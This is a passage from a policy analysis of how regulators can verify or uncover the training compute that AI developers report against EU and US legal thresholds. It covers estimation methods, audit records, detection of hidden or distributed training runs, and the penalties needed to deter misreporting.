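Suppose a developer used 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, for 29 days (about 2.5 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. The total is about 10^25 FLOP, which is the European threshold. At 30% utilisation it would be 7.5 × 10^24, below the threshold, and at 50% it would be 1.25 × 10^25, above it. Erben and colleagues report that language-model training usually achieves between 20% and 60% utilisation, which would give a total between 5 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25.

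Rounding the H100's peak speed to 10^15 also affects the result, and using the exact speed lowers the 40% estimate to 9.9 × 10^24. A wrong assumption about whether the developer used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers has a much larger effect and can make the estimate wrong by a factor of two.

The design-based formula has smaller errors if the auditor knows the true number of parameters and tokens. It leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. An auditor must also apply the formula to each stage of training and count rollouts separately, or the total will leave out a long reinforcement-learning run.

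Across 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. An earlier comparison, in which researchers had to guess some of the inputs, found differences of up to a factor of two. Heim and Koessler acknowledged in 2024 that there was no standard way to measure training compute, but thought the exact method was not critical while the compute used in the largest runs was quadrupling every year. That is reasonable for identifying the largest models, but the method matters for a model declared at 9 × 10^24, because a factor of 1.4 would put the true total at 1.26 × 10^25, above a threshold of 10^25.

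Erben and colleagues suggest combining the two estimates by taking their harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower one. If the design-based estimate is 7 × 10^24 and the hardware-based estimate is 1.4 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold, although the ordinary average is above it. A developer could therefore lower the combined figure by understating one estimate. An auditor should find out why the estimates differ before averaging them.

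### How both estimates can share one error

Two estimates are a useful check only if they come from independent information, and utilisation often does not. Engineers usually calculate it from the model's own design:

Utilisation = (6 × P × tokens processed per second) / (chips × peak speed)

If an auditor puts this figure into the hardware formula, the chips and the peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × P × D again. The two estimates then match exactly, even if the developer has understated the number of parameters.

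To avoid this, the auditor can work backwards from the declared total to the utilisation it implies. In the earlier example, the developer declares 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 200 billion active parameters and 6 trillion training tokens. If the logs show that 10,000 H100s worked on the model for 29 days, the implied utilisation is 29%, which is low but possible.

The auditor can then run the developer's training code on the same kind of cluster for an hour. If the code processes 3.3 million tokens per second, which corresponds to 40% utilisation, the chips could have handled about 8.3 trillion tokens in 29 days, for a total of 9.9 × 10^24. The developer would have to account for the remaining 2.7 × 10^24. Breakdowns are unlikely to explain so large a gap, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures every three hours reduced utilisation in Llama 3's training by only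 about 1%. But the chips may have been running tests or waiting for data, so the gap is a reason to check more records, not proof that the figure is false.

### Records that narrow the range

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs (from the software that assigns jobs to chips) | Which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long | The developer names the jobs, and may have run others on a different cluster |
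| Cloud invoices | How many chip-hours the developer bought | They include idle time and work for customers, and omit chips the developer owns or rents elsewhere |
| Power use | The most chips that could have been running at full power | Chips draw power while waiting for data, and one meter may cover several projects |
| Checkpoints (saved copies of the model) | The number of parameters and, usually, of training steps | The developer can leave some out |
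| Loss curves | Whether the model started untrained and whether a stage is missing | Changes in data or settings also move the curve, and reinforcement learning may hardly affect it |

Checkpoints are especially useful for confirming the amount of data. A developer that processes 16 million tokens in each step needs 375,000 steps to train on 6 trillion tokens. If the last checkpoint of that stage is from step 500,000, the model was trained on about 8 trillion tokens, unless earlier steps processed fewer tokens.

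The start of the loss curve can show whether the developer began with an already trained model. A model with random parameters gives every token in its vocabulary roughly equal probability, so with 128,000 possible tokens its loss begins near the natural logarithm of 128,000, about 11.8. If the curve begins at 2 or 3, the model had already been trained, and the auditor should also ask for the compute used in that earlier training.

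Loss is much less informative about later stages of training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of model capabilities. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of that difference, and an auditor checking only pretraining loss would miss it.

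Energy use provides a rougher check on the declared figure. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them running at full power for 29 days use about 4.9 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. If the chips used twice that much, the developer must have run more of them or run them for longer. The EU AI Act already requires providers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models.

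Several signs suggest that a developer has understated its figure:

- The declared total implies a much lower utilisation than the developer achieved on similar runs.
- Invoices show many more chip-hours than the declared jobs needed, and the developer cannot account for the rest.
- The loss drops sharply between two checkpoints, with no record of the training in between.
- The developer trained with 8-bit numbers but calculated its total from the chip's 16-bit speed.

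Most of these signs can have innocent causes. For example, loss often falls quickly when engineers reduce the size of each adjustment to the parameters near the end of a run. Several signs that indicate the same amount of missing compute would be much harder to explain away.

Regulators can accept summary figures in the initial filing instead of every chip's log. Erben and colleagues suggest the average number of chips in use, the average utilisation and the total running time. They estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, which would make the individual logs unwieldy. A developer should still have to keep the logs so that an auditor can check a sample against the averages.

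### Which checks a regulator can use now

Comparing estimates is the method closest to ready. Erben and colleagues consider it highly feasible in Europe, because the Commission can already request the necessary documents. But the documents come from the provider, so a consistent set of false records could pass.

The study also sets a very loose standard for suspicion: its example of an implausible disagreement is one of more than tenfold. A provider that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^24 would understate its total by a factor of less than six. An auditor with access to the logs should be able to ask about any unexplained gap above the Commission's 30%.

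Cloud companies can supply evidence that the developer does not control. They already record which chips a customer rents, how those chips are connected and how long they run. If a cloud company's records show 10,000 H100s rented for 90 days, the customer could have performed about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. This is an upper limit on the training compute from that cluster, since the customer may also have used the chips for experiments or to serve its users.

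Erben and colleagues judge this check technically feasible but legally difficult, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. As an interim step, they suggest that a developer could voluntarily ask its cloud company for the data and submit it as proof of compliance. This evidence is weaker if the two companies belong to the same group, and records from one cloud company are incomplete if the developer split the work among several.

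A regulator could also infer compute from a model's test scores. This requires no confidential information, but it is the least reliable of the three methods. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137 on the index against o3's 149. An auditor who assumed that a higher score meant more pretraining would probably have ranked the two models in the wrong order. An unusually capable model may also just be efficient, so a high score should lead only to a request for records.

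### Rerunning training and logging it on the chip

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, proposed a stronger test of training records, in which the developer saves checkpoints along with the data used between them. A verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training and checks that the resulting parameters nearly match the saved ones. Repeating 0.1% of a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $7,000 at the rental prices used earlier.

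The match is only approximate, because different chips round numbers differently, and other researchers soon showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this tolerance to forge records. In response, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed tests in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). One test relies on a model temporarily fitting recent training examples unusually well, which helps a verifier check whether the developer trained on the listed data at the listed time. This test caught the known forgeries, but only in experiments on models far smaller than those near today's thresholds.

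Jia and colleagues designed their method to catch people who claim training they never did, whereas a developer avoiding a threshold wants to hide training it has done. The developer would have to leave a gap somewhere between the random starting parameters and the finished model. If the gap is in one interval out of 1,000, checking ten intervals at random has only a 1% chance of finding it. An auditor would do better to repeat the training in the intervals where the parameters changed most. The Commission also counts the compute used to generate private training data, and even a complete set of checkpoints would not reveal that compute.

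Chip-level reporting would make records harder to falsify. Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which chips log their own activity, inspectors regularly check the logs, and governments track where the chips go. Erben and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the technology was not yet available. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, found several promising approaches, including security features built into chips and separate monitoring devices attached to them, but noted that many had yet to be built or tested against determined cheating. A law that takes effect in 2027 should therefore rely on ordinary records and require developers to preserve them.

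### How far outside estimates can stray

Regulators without access to records might turn to public estimates, which can be wrong by a large factor. Kaplan remarked that outsiders had typically overestimated Anthropic's compute, and Vladimir Nesov's reply to backslashN shows how an informed estimate can go wrong. He had worked partly from what the Opus 4 models seemed to cost to run, and revised several assumptions after Anthropic's disclosure. Applying the design-based formula to his numbers gives these totals:

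| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Together, the two changes cut the total by a factor of four and take it below the American threshold, though neither looks large on its own. Reducing the number of parameters lowers compute in two ways, because a smaller model also needs fewer tokens at any given ratio of tokens to parameters. Nesov now also assumes lower utilisation and 16-bit instead of 8-bit training, but the revised numbers are still guesses.

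Epoch AI's documentation for its model database gives 90% intervals of a factor of three either way for entries graded "confident", ten for "likely" and about 31 for "speculative". Even a "confident" estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore have a true value of about 7 × 10^24, below the European threshold. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes Epoch AI's estimates of leading developers' total compute as more tentative than its standard data work.

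A regulator can reasonably use public estimates to decide which developers to question, but should not rely on them to show that a declared figure is false. Faisal reports that Kaplan has proposed placing third-party auditors inside AI companies to verify measurements on models that outsiders cannot access. Kaplan had measures of capability and research speed in mind, but these auditors could also record utilisation and token counts during training, rather than having to reconstruct them afterwards.

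## Finding training runs that were never declared

An auditor checking a declared figure knows which developer, model and records to examine, but a regulator looking for an undeclared run has to search all the large-scale computing within its reach, most of which is being used for something else. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the world has AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million Nvidia H100s. At 40% utilisation, a six-month run at the American threshold of 10^26 operations would use about 16,000 H100s, or about one in a thousand of that total. A run at the European threshold of 10^25 would use about 1,600, or about one in ten thousand.

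A regulator that finds the chips must still show that they trained a model, that the total compute crossed the threshold and that the law covers the developer. The European Commission can sometimes identify an undeclared run by asking providers of models on the market for their compute figures, but this does not help with models that a company keeps to itself.

### Cloud companies' records

The cloud records that help an auditor check a declared figure can also help identify customers who have declared nothing. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, an idea from banking, would require cloud companies to verify the identity of large customers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the companies could also record each customer's corporate structure, ultimate owners and intended use of the computing.

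Executive Order 14110 called for basic know-your-customer (KYC) checks that would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers training highly capable models and report them to the Commerce Department. California's SB 1047 would have required KYC checks on anyone renting enough computing power to train a covered model. Neither is in force, and SB 53 has no such requirement.

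Customer records leave out chips that a developer owns, and they do not show whether rented chips were training a model or serving its users.

### Registers of chips and data centres

A register of chips can include those that cloud records miss. Erben and colleagues suggest starting with public information, such as Meta's announcement that it was buying 350,000 H100s, then requiring owners to report large clusters and chip sellers to report large sales. Sellers are a convenient source because there are few of them.

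The reporting threshold for computing clusters has to be low enough to include those that could carry out a regulated training run. Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster just below that speed would not have had to be reported, yet at 40% utilisation it could reach the order's training threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

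Registers also become outdated as owners move or resell chips, and they miss smuggled chips and those sold before reporting began. Even a perfect register would show only who could have trained a large model.

### Power, heat and satellite images

Governments can look for unregistered sites in satellite images, heat measurements and electricity records. This works best for the largest data centres. The 16,000 H100s in the example above draw about 11 megawatts at full power, not counting cooling. But the 1,600 needed for a run at the European threshold draw only about 1.1 megawatts, less than many factories use.

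Physical evidence can expose a site that its owner failed to register, or one much larger than the owner reported. It is little help in finding a hidden training run inside a known data centre. Erben and colleagues would use this kind of monitoring only as a last resort, for high-risk companies suspected of persistent false reporting.

### Detecting structuring at cloud companies

A developer might try to defeat customer checks by dividing one training run into jobs that each look unimportant. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could usually notice. Their paper, presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, considers three scenarios:

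- The developer runs jobs one after another, each continuing from the partly trained model that the last one produced.
- It runs jobs in parallel under several accounts, and they periodically exchange what they have learned.
- It disguises training as other work, such as serving users or forecasting the weather.

The proposed method relies on a job's total operations, its operations per second, the speed of the connections between its machines, and the amount of data it exchanges with other jobs. Cloud companies can measure these without reading a customer's code or data. The method has four steps:

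1. Label a job "training" if its operations, speed and connections all exceed set limits, and "potentially training" if only some do.
2. Add up a customer's suspect jobs that ran one after another.
3. Add up those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data, then any combinations of the two kinds.
4. Inspect the customer if any total, or the speed it implies, is above the limit.

For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 for individual jobs, so that dividing a run into dozens of parts would not hide it. They also argue that developers cannot defeat the method by disguising a job, because they can add fake activity but cannot remove the operations that training needs. This is a good reason to expect the method to flag hidden runs, but it does not help an inspector distinguish them from other jobs of the same size.

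Their conclusion depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs.
- Those companies can take the measurements while protecting customers' privacy.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a regulator.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

Because of the last assumption, the method only has to make hidden training take three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date.

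The reporting assumption is the weakest, since Seferis and Fist acknowledge that companies now do only some of this reporting and that governments would have to coordinate. They make a reasonable case that detection could work, but they have not tested the method on real records and give no measured success rate. They also note that the public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training.

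### If cloud companies share no data

Seferis and Fist do not analyse the case where a developer spreads its work over several cloud companies that share no information. Each company would see only its own part, so the test of total operations could fail. The test of speed might still work. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so that a developer staying below it needs at least three years to reach the legal threshold. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, that limit is about 10^18 operations per second.

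Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among cloud companies. To finish in 100 days with every share below the speed limit, it would need 14 companies, more than the paper assumes exist. If it took 18 months, it would need only three. A single cloud company can therefore detect a run that has to finish quickly, but detecting a slower one requires shared records. Those records must also identify customers' owners, because the method adds up jobs by customer and the developer could put the shares in different companies' names.

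Regular traffic to another site is another clue, because an ordinary training job exchanges almost no data with the outside world. Seferis and Fist argue that this traffic would be noticeable even if developers reduced it a thousandfold. The experiments they cite used models of at most a billion parameters and reduced the traffic about 500-fold.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Participants exchanged updates only once every 30 steps and compressed each one by a factor of 146, together reducing traffic about 4,400-fold. Each update was about two gigabytes, roughly the size of a film. A traffic limit designed to detect ordinary training could miss a run like this, so regulators would need to lower the limit as methods improve.

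### A run spread over hundreds of small sites

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) considers a developer that uses its own chips and keeps every site too small to require registration. The scenario is based on a treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require registration of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

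Rahman simulates a well-resourced developer trying to match Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. No site exceeds the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and training can last about two years. The sites communicate at 100 megabits per second, like a home internet connection. The regulator searches for the run using satellite images, power and internet records, and inspections.

Splitting a run this way wastes computation because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between updates. Small sites also limit the model's size, so the developer trains a small model on far more data than is efficient. The table shows these effects separately. I used Rahman's efficiency figures to calculate the number of operations performed.

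| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Operations performed | Efficient single-site run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed treaty limit, 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| European threshold, 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| American threshold, 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

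Rahman concludes that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed threshold in this way. The developer would cross them sooner than Rahman suggests, because the legal thresholds apply to all operations performed, including wasted ones. The Llama-sized run is already well above the American threshold.

But a developer would gain little by hiding such a run from today's laws. For $441 million in hardware, it would get a model about as good as one from an efficient run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It could lawfully use eight times that much compute in one data centre and still be below the American threshold. The $31 million run would also produce a worse model than a lawful run just below the European threshold. Rahman notes that the quality adjustment is too harsh on moderate overtraining, which developers often choose because smaller models are cheaper to run. Hiding a run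 makes much more sense under the proposed treaty, where the Llama-sized run would be worth 12 times the permitted compute.

The results are also least certain for the largest runs. Rahman based the efficiency figures on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. The run at 10^26 would need roughly 200 trillion tokens of training data, over ten times what Meta used for Llama 3.1.

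The two-year limit assumes that the treaty has slowed AI progress. Rahman calculates that at present rates of progress, a run longer than about four and a half months would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods. In six months, the 34 sites would perform about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold.

### Defences against distributed training

Rahman rates each defence separately against private developers and states:

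| Defence | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Registering clusters by memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

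Rahman also recommends rewarding whistleblowers, which the next section covers.

Limiting every connection to 10 megabits per second would raise the hardware cost of the 10^25 run from $31 million to $2.8 billion, but no government could impose that limit on ordinary internet users. Monitoring traffic would not work either, because the run needs less capacity than many households have and encryption hides the content.

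In a location check, a chip would answer signals from servers at known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay before each answer limits how far the chip can be from the server. But existing chips lack this feature, and owners cannot add it to any without suitable firmware, so covering most of the world's chips would take years.

Registering clusters by memory as well as speed would close a gap sooner. Under a rule based only on speed, a developer could avoid registration by using older chips that have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty Nvidia A100s are just under the speed limit of 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, against 1,280 for the H100s, so each site can hold a larger model. Rahman therefore proposes registering any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. By Rahman's estimate, the developer would then need about five times as many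 sites to train a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 run would cost about 50% more.

Rahman expects this to spare ordinary servers, but newer ones would exceed the limit, so a regulator would end up registering single machines. By the paper's own figures, eight chips from Nvidia's GB200 system have about 1,540 gigabytes of memory and the speed of 18 H100s.

That may be justified for enforcing a ban at 10^24 operations, but today's laws have much higher thresholds. A drafter could start registration at, say, 100 H100-equivalents or 8,000 gigabytes of memory. A developer would then need at least 16 unregistered sites to reach 10^25 operations in six months, even if splitting the work wasted no computation.

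### Whether decentralised training ends compute thresholds

Dean Ball argued in 2024, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that decentralised training could make compute thresholds unworkable. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule has to exempt small customers, so a developer could avoid it by splitting a run across data centres so that each one's part is below the limit. Ball was unsure whether this would work in practice. Nobody knew then whether a run could span data centres with different owners, how many sites it could use, or whether it could mix types of chip.

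Developers have since answered some of those questions, but only for much smaller runs than the laws cover. The compute figures here are 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Share of the European threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.3% |
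| Orion-100B (stopped early) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | Less than 0.01% |

Covenant-72B, from March 2026, appears to be the largest training run completed over the open internet. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) reports that it had about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, and that the model would have been respectable in 2023 or 2024. *Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which was trained over 40 days on 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, at 63% of a data centre's efficiency.

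A larger parameter count does not necessarily mean more training. Cruz describes the run in *Orion-100B* as a test of the system, and the team stopped it after about two days to save money. At 9,000 tokens per second, the run would have needed almost four years to process as much data as Covenant was trained on. 0G, a company that sells decentralised computing, advertises a method tested at 107 billion parameters, but presents it as a framework, not a finished model.

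Large companies can already link big data centres efficiently. Nvidia reports training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart at over 96% of the speed of one site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers joining sites that use 10 gigawatts in total. Data centres of this size are hard to hide, so finding them is less of a problem than adding up the compute that a training run uses across them.

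The compute used in decentralised training runs over the internet has been growing about 20-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, which doubts that these runs will catch up with the largest conventional ones this decade. But the legal thresholds are much lower. If the trend continued from Covenant-72B, an internet run would cross the European threshold around spring 2027 and the American one less than a year later. A regulator could easily find such a run, because these projects recruit participants publicly and often publish their models, but it would be harder to decide which participant owed the duties.

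Ball is right that a separate limit for each data centre encourages customers to split training runs across sites. A regulator can respond by adding up each customer's use across sites and checking customers' identities at compute levels far below the training threshold. His broader conclusion does not yet follow, because no known decentralised run has come close to a legal threshold, and a hidden one would currently produce a worse model than developers can legally train without taking on any duties.

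### False alarms, privacy and cost

Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed runs, and their method would produce many false alarms. A speed limit of 10^18 operations per second corresponds to about 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation, which a company could easily use to serve a popular model. If 500 customers exceeded the limit for innocent reasons and five others were hiding a run, 99% of the alarms would be false.

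To avoid wasteful inspections, the regulator could first compare the flagged jobs with developers' filings. It could then ask the customers whose jobs were not in the filings for a short explanation, and inspect only those whose answers did not fit the records.

Seferis and Fist would protect privacy by replacing customers' names with codes. Rivals could still guess who the largest customers are, because so few companies rent tens of thousands of chips. If cloud companies reported to each other, those that also develop their own models, such as Google and Microsoft, would learn their competitors' plans. Cloud companies should therefore report in confidence to a regulator instead. The regulator would also have to issue the codes, or it could not match one customer's records from two cloud companies.

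Identity checks cost much less than inspections, so they can apply to smaller amounts of compute. At Heim and Koessler's prices, renting enough compute for 10^24 operations costs about $700,000. A know-your-customer rule starting there would exempt most small businesses and university projects, but a developer would have to split a 10^26-operation run among more than 100 apparently unrelated customers to avoid it. Splitting the run into three or four parts, as in the cases Ball describes, would not be enough.

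Ball also warns that trying to control AI too tightly could push its development out of sight, as drug prohibition did with drugs. This is a stronger objection to a ban than to a duty to test and report, because testing and reporting are a small burden compared with hiding.

### Who could keep a run secret

A frontier company would struggle to hide a large training run from its own staff. Engineers, data-centre workers and finance teams would all see parts of it, and in a company with thousands of employees, many would know what the law required. The company could more easily keep the run's size private than its existence. For example, until December 2026 the public did not know that most of that year's Claude models had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The regulator will therefore usually know about a frontier company's model and need only check how much compute was used to train it.

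A smaller company has fewer people who could reveal a run, but it probably has to rent its chips. KYC rules are therefore most useful for detecting runs by smaller companies, if the rules cover foreign cloud companies or the developer rents at home. If the company instead owned hundreds of small sites, it would need people to buy, install and repair the equipment at each one. This would hide the hardware but expose the run to many more people. Rahman also points out that a private company in a market economy could hardly spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips without leaving financial records.

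A state-backed developer can use government data centres, keep its purchases secret and punish employees who talk. It may never deal with a cloud company that checks its customers. Another government could still limit the developer's supply of chips and look for large sites by satellite, but would depend mainly on its own intelligence agencies to find out whether the chips were training a model.

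## Setting penalties that make accurate reporting pay

Audits, registers and informants will expose only some false compute figures. A developer considering a false report can weigh the chance of a penalty against the gain from misreporting, so the penalty has to be large enough to make up for the cases the regulator misses.

### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of this calculation in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Misreporting does not pay if

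p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the regulator discovers the false figure, proves it false and collects a penalty, F is the penalty, and G is the developer's gain. A regulator that succeeds in one case out of four needs a penalty of more than four times the gain. A developer gains more by misreporting than by lawfully avoiding the threshold, because it escapes the duties without having to train a smaller model.

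A small fixed fine fails to deter misreporting when the developer gains more than the fine. If the gain is $5 million and the maximum fine is $1 million, the developer still gains $4 million even if the regulator catches it every time.

A very large fine can fail to deter because raising the fine lowers the chance that the company pays it in full. Courts may find the fine disproportionate, regulators may settle for less, and a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $50 billion faces a fine of 30% of revenue, or $15 billion. If the regulator would impose it in only 2% of cases, the expected cost is $300 million. A fine of 3%, or $1.5 billion, that the regulator would impose in half of cases has an expected cost of $750 million.

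### The penalties in force

| Law | Maximum | Who enforces it | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission | Intent or negligence |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The Attorney General | None stated |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The Attorney General | None stated |
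| Illinois Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The Attorney General | None stated |

The European amounts come from the European Commission's *Article 101*, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026. The €15 million alternative matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

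Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the legislature cut New York's penalty limits from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. New York and Illinois also charge $1,000 a day if a company fails to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. A state office can impose that penalty after a hearing, without going to court.

The larger state penalties apply only to large frontier developers. If a company with $400 million in revenue fails to publish its report on a frontier model or to disclose a serious incident, none of the three laws' penalty sections applies, so F is zero in the formula above.

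Private parties mostly cannot fill this gap. WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits, but California does not. A customer or rival there might sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice, but would have to show that it had lost money.

### Whether a false figure is itself a violation

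In Europe, a provider can usually be fined for inaccurate reporting. The Commission can fine one that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The same clause refers to formal requests for information, so a provider could argue that it covers only answers to those requests. This argument would rarely prevent a fine, because a missing notice or false technical documentation breaches other duties that also carry fines. A provider has a good defence against a charge of negligence if it used a reasonable method and stayed within the Commission's 30% margin, but not if it ignored its own chip logs.

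In the three states, a false compute figure is normally only evidence, because the laws do not require companies to report their training compute. To win a penalty, an Attorney General would have to prove that the true count exceeded 10^26, that the company was therefore a large frontier developer, and that it failed to publish or report something the law required. The false figure would help explain why the company filed nothing. A company that cited the figure as proof that its model posed no catastrophic risk might also break the ban on materially false statements about such risks, but stating the figure alone probably would not.

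The penalty sections do not require the state to prove intent. Read literally, they cover a company that honestly miscounted its training compute and so published no report, since the good-faith exception protects only statements. The Attorney General could still ask for a small penalty, because the amount depends on how severe the violation was.

New York and Illinois could make it a violation to report a false training-compute figure, and neither would need new legislation. According to the New York State Senate's text, the disclosure statement must contain whatever information the responsible office requires, and the Illinois General Assembly gave its emergency management agency the same power to decide what the statement contains. The office and the agency could each add training compute to the form. But only companies that accept they are large frontier developers will file it, so the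 change would do more to expose false figures from companies that admit they are above the threshold than to expose companies that falsely claim to be below it.

### A developer with $50 billion in revenue

Suppose a company has a turnover of $50 billion a year and expects a new model to add $6 billion a year, of which 40% is profit after the cost of running the model. Releasing the model a month earlier is then worth about $200 million. The table compares this gain with the expected cost of three fines: California's maximum for one violation, a European fine of 1% of turnover, and the European maximum of 3%.

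| Chance of a penalty | $1 million fine | 1% fine ($500 million) | 3% fine ($1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.05 million | $25 million | $75 million |
| 10% | $0.1 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| 25% | $0.25 million | $125 million | $375 million |
| 50% | $0.5 million | $250 million | $750 million |
| 90% | $0.9 million | $450 million | $1.35 billion |

The 3% fine outweighs the gain from earlier release once the chance of a penalty passes about 13%. The $1 million fine never outweighs it, because the company would earn that much in less than four hours of earlier release.

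The 1% column is probably more realistic for Europe, because regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. Ireland's data-protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, about 1% of Meta's revenue for the previous year, under a law that allows 4%. With a 1% fine, accurate reporting pays only if the chance of a penalty exceeds 40%. A three-year delay in payment also cuts the fine's cost to the company by about a quarter, if the company discounts future money at 10% a year.

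A false figure would probably gain a developer less than a month, because none of the four laws makes developers wait for permission to release a model. A company that already tests its models might save only $2 million in staff time and fees. A 3% fine would outweigh that saving at almost any chance of detection, but a $1 million fine would be too small even if detection were certain.

A state could seek several penalties at once, such as one for a missing framework, one for a missing report and one for each missing quarterly summary. With a 50% chance of success, New York would need to prove 135 violations for the penalties to outweigh a $200 million gain. None of the three laws specifies whether a report that stays missing for a year counts as one violation or 365.

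*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a US Senate bill, proposed in September by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting a year could cost about $91 million, so the company would have a reason to end it sooner. A state legislature could also set the maximum penalty at the revenue the model earned while its developer was breaking the law, which would keep the penalty in proportion to the gain.

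### Personal certification and securities law

None of the four laws requires an executive to sign a compute figure. One model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American securities law that requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

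Certification helps because the person who decides whether to misreport also bears some of the risk, however rich the company is. Officers who have to sign tend to ask their staff for written assurances, which would give an auditor a record of who approved each exclusion. The weakness is that it is hard to prove what the officer knew. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of HealthSouth, was the first to stand trial on a Sarbanes-Oxley certification charge, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 despite an accounting fraud of about $2.7 billion at the company. A compute certificate should therefore state that the officer has read the itemised account, including the doubtful exclusions, to make it harder to plead ignorance.

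Securities law already gives listed developers some reason to be accurate. Investors can sue for their losses if a company falsely and knowingly tells them that its models fall below a threshold, and its shares drop when the truth emerges. They must show that the claim was important to investors, which is easier if it hid the risk of a 3% fine. A company can reduce the risk of being sued by saying nothing, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the main rule against misleading investors, even if the company had a duty to disclose. Private developers also face less pressure because they have fewer investors who could sue.

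### Orders to withdraw a model

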